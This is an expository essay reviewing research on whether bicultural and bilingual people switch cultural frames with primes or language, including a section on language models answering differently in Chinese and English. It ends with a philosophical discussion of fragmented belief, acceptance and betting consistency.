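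*Priming Behavior* (2023), a meta-analysis of 351 studies by Dai and colleagues, supports the opposing view. It found a moderate effect that survived several corrections for selective publication. Replication Index's *Priming* (2026), a critical blog post, objects that only three of the 224 reports in the analysis were preregistered and that the effect in those was close to zero. Three reports are too few to settle much, but the objection is sound because statistical corrections rely on guesses about what is missing from the published record, while preregistered studies show directly what happens when researchers fix their plans in advance.

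Other researchers have tested primes meant to change self-construal, which is how much people see themselves as independent individuals or as connected to others. These experiments don't need biculturals, since most people can think of themselves in both ways, but they also assume that a cue makes one way of thinking more accessible. *Experimental priming of independent and interdependent activity does not affect culturally variable psychological processes* (Magid, Sarkol and Mesoudi, 2017) cites an average effect of 0.34 across 67 earlier studies. In the paper's two experiments, people played computer games or folded origami, either alone or as a group with shared rewards. Neither kind of activity convincingly changed how people saw themselves or how they reasoned.

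Wu's conference poster *Self-construal priming does not shift self-descriptions* reports a preregistered study of 468 students in Shenzhen that came closer to the usual method. Some students read a story about a general who chose a warrior to benefit either himself or his family, while others circled "I" or "we" in a short essay. The students then described themselves, rated their values and judged a woman who was too absorbed in a book to give her friend directions. Neither prime changed any of the answers, and the statistical tests favored no effect. Wu concludes that culture works more like a habit than a set of ideas that cues can easily bring to mind.

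It is also unclear what such primes change when they work. Yang and Vignoles (2020), in *Self-construal priming reconsidered*, tested the warrior story and another common priming task on 118 British and 178 Chinese participants. The two tasks affected different aspects of self-construal, and neither closely reproduced the existing differences between the two groups. A prime can therefore change people's answers without making them think like members of another culture.

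The most relevant test of the basic mechanism may be the *Registered Replication Report on Srull* (2018), in which many laboratories repeated a 1979 experiment by Srull and Wyer. Participants worked with sentences that were mostly hostile or mostly not, then judged ambiguous behavior. The fish task also depends on a cue changing how people see something ambiguous. The hostile sentences shifted one measure by less than a tenth of a point in the predicted direction and another by about as much in the opposite direction. The researchers concluded that the method does not produce an effect that others could routinely detect.

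Some newer work is more favorable. In an experiment with 233 bilingual young adults, Xie and Ng compared each person's ratings after different primes and reported that participants could shift between cultures. Unlike the fish experiments, this design can show switching within one person, but participants who see several primes in a row can also more easily guess what the researchers are comparing.

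The null result from Hong Kong deserves more weight than the positive one. It comes from 25 times as many people as Wang and colleagues tested there, the researchers committed to their analyses in advance, and it agrees with most independent tests of similar primes. But Wang and colleagues' result is too strong to dismiss, and nobody has explained it. Biculturals may still switch frames even if the images don't make them do so. A picture on a screen is a much weaker cue than an evening with one's grandparents, where other people speak, expect things and respond. The experiments were meant to isolate one part of that situation, and that part may have little effect by itself.

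### An experiment that could settle it

The two teams could resolve most of this by running one experiment together. They would agree on the design and analysis in advance, and a journal would commit to publishing the result whatever it was. Several laboratories would collect the data so that the outcome wouldn't depend on how one team runs its studies.

The participants should include young people who grew up in Hong Kong, students who grew up on the mainland, and people of the same age elsewhere who know little about Chinese culture. This last group would replace the older adults, so the groups would no longer differ in age. A week before the experiment, everyone would answer questions about where they grew up, how much contact they have with each culture and whether the two feel compatible. The week's gap would keep these questions from acting as primes.

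The researchers would first check that young people recognize the pictures and connect them with everyday life in the culture. They would then randomly assign each person to Chinese, American or neutral pictures, and to one of the two teams' fish tasks. Half the participants would name the country in each picture before the fish task and half afterward. If the effect appeared only when people named the country first, drawing attention to the culture would be part of the explanation. At the end, participants would say what they thought the experiment was about and which answers the researchers wanted.

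The teams would also need to agree on how small an effect is too small to matter. A reasonable limit is a d of 0.2, at which someone who saw American pictures would give a more internal answer than someone who saw a different set about 56% of the time. Detecting an effect of that size with 90% power takes about 525 people per set of pictures in each population, or roughly 4,700 across the three populations. That is a large sample, but less than twice the number of people Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales have already tested.

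If both fish tasks showed an effect in Hong Kong and on the mainland but not in the comparison group, the original theory would have passed its hardest test, and the six null results would need another explanation. An effect on the mainland alone would support the idea that Hong Kong has changed. If only Wang and colleagues' questions produced an effect, the dispute would be about what those questions measure. If the confidence intervals for both tasks fell entirely below 0.2, psychologists should stop using cultural pictures as evidence that biculturals switch frames.

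## What changes when bilinguals change language

A language is harder to ignore than a picture. A student can forget a picture of the Great Wall before the fish appears, but someone answering a questionnaire in Chinese has to use Chinese for every question. Most bilinguals have also argued, apologized and told jokes in each of their languages, often with different people, so a language may bring back much more of a culture than a picture does.

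When a bilingual person's answer changes with the language, the reason is often unclear. Suppose a woman describes herself to a researcher as shy in Spanish, and a month later as outgoing in English. She may see herself differently in the two languages, which would be a change of belief. Or her view of herself may be the same, but she expresses it more boldly in English because she thinks English speakers expect that. Or using a second language may change how she deals with the question, for instance by making the words feel less personal.

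### Five explanations for a changed answer

| Explanation | Which way answers should move | Who should move most, or when |
|---|---|---|
| The language activates a culture | Toward the culture of the language | People who have absorbed both cultures |
| Cultural accommodation | Toward what the person thinks speakers of the language are like, or expect | When one of those speakers is listening |
| Ethnic affirmation | Away from the culture of the language | On questions that matter to the person's ethnic identity |
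| Translation | Toward whatever the translated wording makes easier to accept | All bilinguals, bicultural or not |
| Foreign-language effect | The same way in any foreign language | People who learned the language late or speak it less well |

Cultural accommodation resembles the idea that people switch to a perceived consensus, and ethnic affirmation is a contrast response to a language cue.

Translation is a serious problem because the usual check, having someone else translate the text back, can miss differences in meaning. *Is It Culture or Is It Language?* (Ji, Zhang and Nisbett, 2004) gives the example of "pride", which Chinese can express as *jiao'ao*, usually a criticism, or *zihao*, always a compliment. Both words would be translated back as "pride", although Chinese readers would respond to them very differently.

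### Values

Some of the earliest evidence pointed to ethnic affirmation. In 1980 Kuo-shu Yang and Michael Bond gave bilingual students in Hong Kong a questionnaire about traditional Chinese beliefs, in either Chinese or English. One statement, which Oyserman and Lee quote, was that a student should tolerate a teacher's wrongdoing and not disclose it. Students who answered in English gave more traditional answers. The colonial language probably reminded them that they were Chinese, and they affirmed that identity in their answers. It's unlikely that reading English made them more traditional in a lasting way.

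Two years later, the same researchers reported that students affirmed Chinese views on some questions and accommodated on others. Researchers usually cite Bond's 1983 study as a case of accommodation because Hong Kong bilinguals gave more Western answers to a values survey in English than in Chinese.

The average effect of language is close to zero, as it could be if some people accommodate while others affirm. Oyserman and Lee's meta-analysis included ten experiments that compared English with Chinese, Cebuano, Nepali or Russian. Lee, Oyserman and Bond (2010), in *Am I doing better than you?*, report an average effect of d = 0.10, with a confidence interval that included zero. They suggest that some experimenters drew attention to the language. People who notice a possible influence on their answers often overcorrect for it, which would look like ethnic affirmation even in someone with no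 strong ethnic feelings.

### Self-description

In 2002, Michael Ross, Elaine Xun and Anne Wilson randomly assigned Chinese-born students in Canada to answer questions about themselves in Chinese or English. According to Lee and colleagues, those who used English described themselves more positively and reported higher self-esteem. The students who used Chinese agreed more with Chinese cultural views.

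Lee and colleagues then ran three studies at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, where students use both languages every day and would find neither surprising. In the first, 99 students rated how well 46 traits, such as "considerate" and "phony", described them compared with the average student. In the second, 76 students wrote about a time they had resisted or given in to a temptation, then guessed whether the average student would have done the same.

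The third study gave students 15 seconds for each of six difficult math questions. The computer then told each student that they had answered two correctly and that others in the room had averaged 3.7. The students rated how close they felt to the others who had taken the test.

| What students rated (1 to 9) | In English | In Chinese | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own traits, compared with the average student's | 5.65 | 5.44 | 0.29 |
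| Own moral conduct, compared with the average student's | 6.18 | 5.33 | 0.54 |
| Closeness to students who had done better | 3.47 | 5.11 | 0.92 |

Higher scores in the first two rows mean a more flattering comparison. The last row covers the 85 students who went straight to the test. Another 89 first ranked their values and explained why one value was important, a task that usually makes failure less threatening. Among these students, the language made almost no difference (d = 0.16).

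The language seems to have affected how students dealt with failing in front of other people, not just how they spoke. If Chinese only called for more polite answers, students should have sounded warmer in Chinese whether or not they had thought about their values, and they should also have reported feeling closer to their friends. But their ratings of friends were the same in both languages.

The evidence for the smaller effects is weaker. Lee and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. With an ordinary two-tailed test, the first study has a p-value of about 0.06. In that study, they also assigned language by discussion section rather than by student, and there were only four sections.

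### Personality

In *Do bilinguals have two personalities?*, Ramírez-Esparza, Gosling and colleagues (2006) first compared how people in the United States and Mexico who spoke only one language rated themselves on a personality questionnaire. The English speakers scored higher on extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness. The researchers then tested 225 Spanish-English bilinguals from both countries. According to *Hablo Inglés y Español*, a later paper on how language affects self-views, the bilinguals had an interview and filled in the questionnaire in one language, then did both again in the other.

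The bilinguals scored higher in English on the same three traits. Ramírez-Esparza told Scientific American that the changes were modest.

The match with people who speak only one language seems to show that each language activates its culture, but a bad translation could also produce that match. If the Spanish for "talkative" sounded a little rude, people in Mexico and bilinguals answering in Spanish would both agree with it less. The researchers therefore checked the translations and, according to The Psychologist, found that wording caused none of the effects.

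A newer study, *Language Dominance and Cultural Identity Predict Variation in Self-Reported Personality* (2024), complicates the cultural explanation. It tested 133 Hispanic bilinguals in English and Spanish. They again scored higher in English on agreeableness and conscientiousness, but also on neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel upset. Extraversion was higher in whichever language a person used more and knew better. People may therefore feel less outgoing in Spanish simply because they are less fluent in it.

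The same study measured how strongly participants identified with each culture. Those with a stronger American identity were less neurotic, and those with a stronger Hispanic identity were more agreeable. If English made people more like the most American members of the group, it should have lowered their neuroticism, and nothing suggests it should have made them more agreeable. Only the change in conscientiousness fits this explanation. Differences between people don't have to match changes within a person, but the result makes it harder to say that English simply activates an American self.

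Some studies find no significant change. For *Is personality reflected in the gestures of second language speakers?*, 39 people in Hong Kong completed the same personality questionnaire in Chinese and, about 18 months later, in English. None of the trait scores differed significantly between languages, and the effects were small. However, the participants were not fully bilingual, and a study this small could easily miss a modest change.

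Language may also affect how consistent people think they are. *Does language affect personality perception?* (Chen, Benet-Martínez and Ng, 2013) found, across four studies with a total of 532 Chinese-English bilinguals, that ratings of personality varied more in Chinese than in English. The participants also showed more dialectical thinking in Chinese, meaning they more readily accepted change and contradiction. So the language of the question may affect whether a bilingual sees two conflicting descriptions of themselves as a problem.

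### Who is listening, and who is answering

Researchers can test for accommodation by changing the listener, as Chen and Bond did with Hong Kong bilinguals in *Two languages, two personalities?* (2010). In the first study, participants rated themselves, a typical native speaker of Chinese and a typical native speaker of English. The second study measured personality at three different times, using questionnaires and conversations with people of different ethnicities, and observers rated how the participants came across.

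Scientific American's *Polyglots Might Have Multiple Personalities* reports that the students in Chen and Bond's study seemed more assertive, extraverted and open in English. Their ideas about typical speakers and the ethnicity of the person they were talking to also affected the results. Translation can't explain the effect of the other person's ethnicity. Chen and Bond conclude that a second language brings to mind the norms people associate with its speakers, and that people then behave accordingly.

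This supports accommodation but doesn't rule out cultural activation. A white interviewer is both an audience and a reminder of Western culture, so both explanations predict that the interviewer will make a difference.

Changes in expression may also change beliefs. Chen, Lam and colleagues (2014), in *The conscientiousness paradox*, found that the language of an interview and the ethnicity of the interviewer changed both how participants conveyed their competence and how they evaluated themselves. Someone who speaks confidently to suit an interviewer may notice how they sound and conclude that they are good at the work. The study did not test this order of events, but if it occurs, accommodating an interviewer can sometimes change people's own views.

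Another approach is to compare bilinguals who have absorbed both cultures with those who have absorbed only one. David Luna, Torsten Ringberg and Laura Peracchio did this in 2008 with Hispanic women in the United States. Language Log's *Language and personality* (2008) critiques their work in detail. In the main study, 93 bilingual women rated themselves on traits that suggest self-sufficiency or dependence on others. A positive score in the table means self-sufficiency was higher.

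| Group | In Spanish | In English |
|---|---|---|
| Bicultural | 0.16 | −0.48 |
| Mainly Hispanic | −0.80 | −0.35 |
| Mainly Anglo | −0.40 | −0.70 |

Only the bicultural women's scores changed significantly. They also rated themselves as more assertive in Spanish (5.55 out of 7) than in English (4.91). If the Spanish questionnaire had merely used more flattering words, all three groups should have scored higher in Spanish.

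The contrast between the groups is less clear than it looks, though. The mainly Hispanic women's scores changed by 0.45, not much less than the bicultural women's 0.64, but in the opposite direction. Luna and his co-authors did not report how many women were in each group, so the 0.45 change may have fallen short of statistical significance only because the group was small. The bicultural women's answers also moved against the stereotype of Hispanic women as dependent. The researchers argue that this stereotype is out of date and that Hispanic women now value independence more, but evidence that a language activates a culture is much stronger when people agree beforehand on what the culture is like.

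A smaller study in the same paper used reaction times, which are harder for participants to adjust to please a researcher. In English, 28 bicultural students took 167 milliseconds longer to sort words when "feminine" shared a key with "self-sufficient" than when it shared a key with "other-dependent". In Spanish, the delay was 127 milliseconds. The difference suggests that at least part of the change happens before people choose what to say. But Language Log points out that Spanish words have grammatical gender, which might itself affect how quickly people sort them into masculine and feminine.

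### Grouping a monkey with a panda or a banana

Ji and colleagues used a task that gives people little reason to try to make a good impression. They showed people three words, such as "monkey", "panda" and "banana", and asked which two were most closely related. Pairing monkey with panda groups them by category, since both are animals, while pairing monkey with banana groups them by relationship, since monkeys eat bananas. Earlier research had found that Americans tend to group by category and Chinese people by relationship.

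The first study compared 43 European Americans, who answered in English, with 250 Chinese students in Beijing and Michigan. The researchers randomly assigned the Chinese students to answer in English or Chinese. Culture made a difference even when everyone used English in the United States. European Americans grouped more by category than students from mainland China and Taiwan did (d of about 0.6, from the published test statistics), and more than students from Hong Kong and Singapore did (about 0.7).

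The second study tested students in Beijing and Hong Kong in both languages, about two weeks apart. The next table, again calculated from the test statistics, shows how much more often the Chinese participants grouped by relationship in Chinese than in English.

| Participants | Design | d |
|---|---|---|
| 45 mainland and Taiwan Chinese in Michigan | One language each | 0.98 |
| 119 students in Beijing | One language each | 0.42 |
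| 86 Hong Kong and Singapore Chinese in Michigan | One language each | 0.24 |
| 57 students in Beijing | Both languages | 0.68 |
| 46 students in Hong Kong | Both languages | Below 0.15 |

The last two values measure change within individuals, so they are not strictly comparable with the others. Ji and colleagues say the groups from Hong Kong and Singapore showed no language effect. The first study does not establish this, because its estimate of 0.24 was too uncertain to rule out a moderate effect, and the test for a difference between the Chinese groups was not significant. The second study gives much better evidence that language affects students in Beijing more than it affects students in Hong Kong.

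The researchers attribute this to how people learned English. In Hong Kong, children typically start at about three and grow up with both languages around them, so the two may share one set of concepts. Students in mainland China usually started English after elementary school and rarely used it outside class, so they may have a separate set of concepts for each language. This resembles Martin and Shao's theory that children who grow up with mixed cultures form one hybrid frame.

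If the grammar or vocabulary of Chinese made people notice relationships, it should have affected students from Hong Kong too. But their upbringing doesn't prevent every effect of language, because Lee and colleagues later found large effects among Hong Kong students reacting to failure. Perhaps these students have the same concepts of monkeys and bananas in both languages, but have learned to deal with embarrassment differently in each.

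A bilingual person who groups a monkey with a panda in one language and with a banana in the other can know all along that both relationships are real. Switching languages changes which one comes to mind first or seems more important. This is good evidence that language can affect how people approach a problem while their beliefs stay the same.

### When a foreign language feels less emotional

The results so far could have less to do with culture if people think differently in any language they learned late. In the best-known example, *Your Morals Depend on Language* (2014), Albert Costa and colleagues asked people whether they would push a large man off a footbridge to stop a trolley that was about to kill five others. Among 725 native speakers of Spanish or English, 18% said yes in their native language and 44% did in the other language. About 80% in either language said they would flip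 a switch to divert the trolley from the five toward one person.

This design separates the foreign-language effect from the activation of a culture. Native English speakers became more willing to push the man when using Spanish, and native Spanish speakers became more willing when using English. If something in English-speaking culture had caused the effect, the English speakers should have become less willing in Spanish. Translation can't easily explain the result either, because wording that made pushing sound milder in one language should have shifted the two groups in opposite directions.

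People's moral judgments can change when they use a foreign language, possibly because they think harder or because they feel less. *Thinking More or Feeling Less?* (Hayakawa et al., 2017) found more support for the second explanation. Most people learned "you mustn't hurt anyone" from a parent, in their first language, and the rule may have less force in a language they learned from a textbook.

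Meta-analyses support the effect. *The Foreign Language Effect on Decision-Making* (Francesca Circi and colleagues, 2021) found that people using a foreign language were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several and less averse to risk. A 2022 meta-analysis by Stankovic and colleagues also found the effect on moral choices, but concluded that it depends on the kind of bilingual.

Several results that look cultural could therefore have another cause. Chen, Chung-Fat-Yim and Marian (2022), in *Cultural Experience Influences Multisensory Emotion Perception in Bilinguals*, mention a study in which Greek-English bilinguals felt concern for a story's protagonist when they heard the story in Greek, but indifference when they heard it in English. Greek culture may encourage more concern for others. But if these listeners learned English later than Greek, any sad story might have moved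 them less in English.

The monkey and panda results raise the same problem. English is more foreign to a student in Beijing than to one in Hong Kong, so a foreign-language effect could also be larger in Beijing. Among the Chinese students in Michigan, scores on a standard English test did not correlate with how they grouped the words, which counts against an explanation based on fluency. But someone can be very good at a language and still find it less emotional. The best test would be whether Americans who know Chinese group more by relationship in Chinese. Ji and colleagues considered this, but found it almost impossible to recruit Americans who could read both languages.

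*Bilinguismo Tardio y Personalidad en Adultos Argentinos y Estadounidenses* (2025) applied this kind of crossed design to personality, with 72 Argentines and 59 Americans who had learned the other group's language late. Native language had no significant effect on personality profiles, so this sample gives little sign of a cultural difference that either language could activate.

In the Hong Kong math test, native speakers of Chinese distanced themselves from students who did better, and did so more in English than in Chinese. Activation of a more competitive culture and accommodation to it both explain this better than the foreign-language effect does. If English had made failure less painful, they should have had less reason to distance themselves.

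### The same switch in language models

Language models also switch, without an upbringing or ethnic loyalty to explain it. In *Cultural Tendencies in Generative AI* (2025), Jackson Lu, Lesley Song and Lu Zhang gave OpenAI's GPT a large set of psychological measures in Chinese and English. Its answers in Chinese emphasized relationships with others and the context of events more, while its answers in English emphasized the individual and formal categories more. The researchers found the same pattern in ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. GPT also recommended advertisements that appealed to relationships more often in Chinese than in English.

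A language model learns from text, and people who write in Chinese and English tend to write somewhat different things. The result shows that these differences are enough to produce answers that look like cultural frame switching, without anyone feeling Chinese in one language and American in the other. For the same reason, a change in a bilingual person's answers when they switch languages is weak evidence that they have two identities.

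The models' answers don't show that people switch in the same way. Children learn a language along with faces, meals and punishments, and they can resent a culture as well as absorb it. The models' answers also don't rule out translation as an explanation, since a Chinese questionnaire may differ in meaning from an English one for a model as much as for a person.

Lu and his co-authors also found that telling the model to take the role of a Chinese person shifted its answers. So prompting in Chinese isn't the only way to get typically Chinese answers from GPT, just as a bilingual can explain in English what their grandparents would say. Both models are several generations behind those of late 2026, and companies have since changed how they train models, so the difference between languages could be much larger or smaller in current models.

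## When a person counts as believing two conflicting accounts

Philosophers disagree about what belief is, so they can agree on everything a switcher says and does, in both languages and with all kinds of people, and still disagree about what that person believes.

Suppose Mei's parents hope that her brother will leave his engineering job and run the family restaurant. On Sundays Mei eats with her parents, thinks about what the family needs, and estimates a 40% chance that he will take over within a year. On Mondays she has lunch with colleagues, thinks about what he wants, and estimates a 2% chance. She is sincere both times and hears no news of him in between.

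### Two maps of the same town

In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), the philosopher David Lewis describes a similar muddle about Princeton. He used to think that Nassau Street ran roughly east-west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant within 20 degrees, so the three beliefs could not all be true. Lewis says he believed each of them but never their conjunction. His beliefs came in overlapping fragments, which guided him in different situations. One fragment included the belief about the street, another included the belief about the railroad, and both included the belief that the two were parallel.

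This matters to logicians because, in classical logic, a contradiction implies everything. Someone who believed all three claims together would be committed to believing that Princeton is in France. Some logicians wanted to change the rules of inference to prevent this. Lewis replies that people avoid this problem by not reasoning from a mixture of fragments. He counts a person as believing whatever any single fragment contains or implies. By that rule, Mei believes that her brother has a 40% chance of coming home and also that he has a 2% chance, but she doesn't believe that he has both.

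When Lewis put his beliefs together, he concluded that the street and the railroad both run northeast-southwest. He kept the belief that the two fragments shared and gave up the two that conflicted. If he had chosen one fragment over the other, he would still have been wrong about the town.

Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, argues that a single inconsistent map would not explain how people like Lewis behave. Someone who thought Princeton was geometrically impossible might give up at every corner. Egan imagines Lewis instead confidently pointing one way for north on Nassau Street and a different way on the train. Each action makes sense on a consistent map, so Egan adopts Seth Yalcin's image of belief as an atlas from which people select a map to steer by.

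A description of someone's conflicting beliefs should also include when the person uses each one. *Fragmentation and information access* (Elga and Rayo, 2019) describes a crime witness who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of lineups but helps a police artist draw a fat man with no beard. A second witness does the reverse. "Believes he had a beard and believes he didn't" fits both witnesses, so it doesn't distinguish them. Elga and Rayo record such differences in an access table, which lists the information a person can immediately use in each situation. Mei's access table might look like this.

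| Situation | Information she can use |
|---|---|
| Her parents ask about her brother | He has always come home when the family needed him |
| Her colleagues ask about him | He loves his job and dislikes restaurant work |
| A form asks for reasons on both sides | Both of these |

A table with a separate row for every meal would list Mei's answers without explaining them. Elga and Rayo want rows narrow enough to capture what a person does but broad enough to show a pattern. If "with her parents" is a useful row, it should also help predict what Mei says on Sundays about a cousin's divorce.

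Two fragments can be active at the same time. Egan adapts an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, in which a man plays expert chess while giving his classmates sincere but terrible advice. One body of beliefs guides his moves while another guides his speech. If minds can work this way, the claim that two conflicting frames cannot be used together may hold only within a single task.

The idea applies to general theories as well as to streets and faces. Fischer, Allen and Engelhardt (2023), in *Fragmented and conflicted*, use it to motivate the hypothesis that ordinary people have two incompatible conceptions of vision, one in which they see objects directly and another in which they see them indirectly. If that is right, a person can have conflicting theories without having two cultures.

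Supporters of fragmentation disagree about whether Mei believes both figures. According to Elga and Rayo, Stalnaker's 1984 book *Inquiry* shares Lewis's rule that a person believes a claim if at least one of their belief states entails it. Elga and Rayo reject this rule and would say that Mei believes something only if her access table predicts enough of the behavior people expect from someone who believes it. Lewis also allows a stricter rule, on which a person believes only what every fragment contains. Under that rule, Mei believes neither figure, but she still believes whatever her Sunday and Monday fragments share, such as that her parents are getting old.

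### Reasoning from a claim without believing it

Mei might instead have one settled opinion and set it aside on Sundays. Philosophers call this acceptance, which means treating a claim as true for a purpose, whether or not one believes it. Soter, in *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, quotes L. Jonathan Cohen's 1989 definition of accepting a claim as adopting "a policy of deeming, positing, or postulating" it as a premise. Soter's example is a lawyer who believes that her client is guilty but accepts his innocence while trying the case, and need not accept it when she is with her friends.

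Bratman (1992) argues in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept something in one context and not in another. He distinguishes acceptance from supposing or pretending. A lawyer who accepts that her client is innocent does more than imagine it, because she chooses her witnesses and questions on that basis.

On this account, Mei may think all week that her brother has a 2% chance of coming home, yet plan on Sundays as though he might well return, because her parents aren't ready to give up on him and she wants to help them prepare. She might also believe neither view, just as a family mediator could reason from the parents' view in one meeting and the brother's in the next without having any opinion about what he will do.

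Accepting a claim involves more than saying it to please people. If Mei accepts that "he may come back," she will advise her parents to keep the restaurant's lease. She would have no reason to act on the claim if she said it only to keep the peace.

Soter describes acceptance as a conscious and voluntary act, and most of the switching in earlier experiments does not look like that. Chinese students who called pistachios "happy nuts" after seeing Chinese images had presumably not adopted a policy of doing so. Acceptance is more plausible when a person knows which audience they are addressing and has a reason to think in that audience's terms.

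Soter also proposes that when people accept something, they stop a belief from having its usual effects, using the same mechanisms they use to stop anger from affecting what they do. If this takes effort, Mei should sometimes slip back to 2% at her parents' table when she is tired or distracted.

Soter also points out that it would be odd to believe on Tuesdays, but not on Thursdays, that Mercury is the planet closest to the sun. Lewis's Princeton example is almost as odd, though he did not choose to think one thing by the tracks and another on the street. Soter regards acceptance as compatible with fragmented belief. Mei could have two sets of beliefs about her brother and, on some Sundays, deliberately set both aside.

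### When neither yes nor no is right

Schwitzgebel (2001), in *In-Between Believing*, argues that it can be slightly inaccurate both to say that a person believes something and to say that they don't. Rowbottom (2007), in *"In-Between Believing" and Degrees of Belief*, recounts the examples. In one, Antonio feels certain in some situations, such as when a child is born, that God exists, and equally certain in others that God doesn't. In another, a teacher always lists the low prime numbers correctly but often gives her class a definition that counts 1 as prime.

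For Schwitzgebel, believing something means having a cluster of tendencies to speak, act, expect and feel in certain ways. In an example he takes from Gilbert Ryle, someone who believes that the ice is thin warns other people, skates warily and imagines accidents. A person may have only some of the tendencies that go with a belief, and no exact number is needed to count as believing it.

A later paper, *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010), compares such people to a computer that rarely crashes except just after printing. "It's stable" is a fair answer to someone who wants to play games on a plane, but not to someone who wants to print a dissertation. Similarly, "Mei thinks he might come home" is a fair answer to an aunt who wants to know whether Mei will support her at Sunday dinner. A fuller answer has to describe what Mei does on both days.

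Some philosophers count only a person's considered judgments as beliefs and treat the rest as habit. By that standard, the woman who warned her son about wet hair believes only that viruses cause colds. Schwitzgebel replies with the case of Juliet, a professor who argues sincerely that all races are equally intelligent but expects less of her black students, which affects how she grades them. He also rejects the idea that judgment responds to evidence and habit doesn't. People who start parking in a new lot soon turn the right way when they leave the office, and many considered opinions survive a great deal of contrary evidence.

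The reply works better for Juliet than for the mother, who would laugh at her own warning if asked about it. Considered judgment doesn't help with Mei, because she can think carefully on both days and reach a different conclusion on each.

Rowbottom thinks that ordinary degrees of belief can describe all of this. Mei would have one degree of belief at a time, and it would be very sensitive to her surroundings. Schwitzgebel objects that this account can't describe a person's overall view. It doesn't settle what Juliet thinks of race while she mows the lawn with her mind on something else. It also can't describe her while she grades a black student's essay on racial equality, when she undervalues the essay but agrees with its conclusion.

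The in-between view is closer to fragmentation than it first appears. Elga and Rayo borrow Schwitzgebel's account of when to say that someone believes something, and Egan is unsure how different the two views are. But a fragmented mind contains coherent bodies of belief, each used in its own range of situations, while Schwitzgebel allows a person's tendencies to divide in any way, including ways that don't fit neatly into coherent bodies of belief.

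### Telling the accounts apart

The accounts predict different behavior in some situations, although they were not presented as rival experimental hypotheses. One such situation is when Mei is alone in her parents' kitchen and can bet her own money on whether her brother will come home. Another is when her colleagues tell her on Monday that he has just bought an apartment near his office.

| Account | Betting alone at her parents' house | News she hears on Monday | Someone points out the conflict |
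|---|---|---|---|
| Fragmented belief | She bets as if the chance were 40% | It may not affect what she says on Sunday | She is surprised and tries to work out which figure is right |
| Acceptance, with a belief in 2% | She bets as if the chance were 2% | It changes her belief everywhere | She already knew, and can say why she reasons differently on Sundays |
| In-between belief | Her bets, plans and feelings may disagree even on the same day | It may change some reactions and not others | She may agree that one figure is wrong and keep reacting as before |

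The prediction about news comes from Egan's discussion of updating. If every piece of evidence reached every fragment, the fragments would gradually become alike. Egan describes a friend whose television went off in a power cut and who then went upstairs to check email on a computer. The friend knew that a computer needs electricity, but the beliefs that guided the trip upstairs did not yet include the power cut.

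The last row is the hardest to test because the in-between view is compatible with so many patterns. That is a weakness for predicting what Mei will do, though Schwitzgebel mainly wants to describe people like her accurately. A person can also fit different rows on different subjects. The fish experiments can't distinguish between the accounts, because a participant's single explanation after seeing one set of pictures fits all of them.

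A person can fail to connect two beliefs without having stored them separately. Wolfgang Schwarz gives the example of a bad chess player who chooses the worse of two moves. The player took into account the rules and the position of the pieces but failed to see that together they imply the other move is better. Likewise, if Mei fills in the form, lists her reasons on both sides and still can't arrive at a figure, she has all the information in front of her but hasn't worked out how it fits together, so fragmentation doesn't explain her difficulty.

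### Buying at 40 and selling at 2

Philosophers often measure belief by the bets a person would accept. Rowbottom quotes one reason from Frank Ramsey, who observed in 1926 that people often feel nothing about the things they believe most strongly. Antonio's elation in church may therefore be a poor guide to how likely he thinks it is that God exists.

Imagine a ticket that pays $100 if Mei's brother takes over the restaurant within a year, and nothing otherwise. On Sunday she thinks the chance is 0.40, so she buys the ticket at a fair price of 0.40 × $100, or $40. On Monday she thinks the chance is 0.02, so she sells it at a fair price of $2. Because she no longer has the ticket, she has lost $38 whether or not her brother takes over the restaurant.

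People can lose money in the same way after an ordinary change of mind, even when their reasoning is sound. Suppose that on Sunday Mei knows her brother will hear the next day about a promotion, and she gives him an even chance of getting it. She will put the chance of his coming home at 0.02 if he gets it and 0.78 if he doesn't. Her Sunday price is the average of those figures, 0.40, so it already takes both possibilities into account.

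| What happens on Monday | New probability | She sells for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| He doesn't get the promotion | 0.78 | $78 | Gains $38 |
| He gets the promotion | 0.02 | $2 | Loses $38 |
| No news, only lunch with colleagues | 0.02 | $2 | Loses $38 |

With the promotion, Mei is as likely to gain as to lose, and nobody can tell on Sunday which it will be unless they know something about the promotion that she doesn't. With the lunch, anyone who knows her habits can predict the direction and size of the change. They could sell her a ticket every Sunday, buy it back every Monday and make $38 a week.

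Her opinions also fit together differently in the two cases. Rowbottom quotes the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who held that a person who gets new evidence applies an opinion they already had about what to think given that evidence, rather than correcting their earlier opinion. On Sunday, Mei already thinks her brother would almost certainly stay if he got the promotion, but she doesn't think he would almost certainly stay if she had lunch with her colleagues.

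Rowbottom uses de Finetti's point to argue that someone can consistently give different probabilities in different situations if their background information differs. Mei could be consistent in this way if she had learned something about her brother from her colleagues. But she would still have that information the following Sunday, unless she forgot it. If she goes back to 40% as soon as she sits down with her parents, the lunch probably changed which considerations came to mind and gave her no new evidence.

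### What the loss does and doesn't prove

Mei may not be irrational, because the prices may not reflect her beliefs. She might pay $40 in front of her parents to show faith in her brother, and sell for $2 because she dislikes making money from his troubles. If so, loyalty and embarrassment explain the prices, and her opinion may not have changed.

Mei can also refuse to trade. If she knows about her habit, she might still think on Sunday that the ticket is worth $40, but ask a friend to keep it until the end of the year so that she can't sell it at lunch. This protects her money, but she still changes her mind about what the ticket is worth. Defenders of the betting argument can therefore say that the loss was only a sign of the problem, which is that she considers two incompatible prices fair and has learned nothing that explains the difference.

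But people can trade at incompatible prices without anyone making a mistake. If Mei's father buys the ticket for $40 and her mother, who disagrees with him, sells it for $2, the household is certain to lose $38, yet neither parent has been irrational, because each traded at a price that matched their own opinion. If Mei's beliefs are fragmented, she resembles this couple. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo develop a decision theory for such minds that assigns a separate set of probabilities to each kind of choice. Each of Mei's trades is reasonable given the probabilities available to her at the time.

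The comparison with a couple has limits. Mei's father may have evidence that her mother lacks, and they may reasonably weigh their shared evidence differently, whereas Mei has the same memories of her brother on Sunday and Monday. She also has to live with the combined result, so she has more reason than two strangers would to ask why her prices differ.

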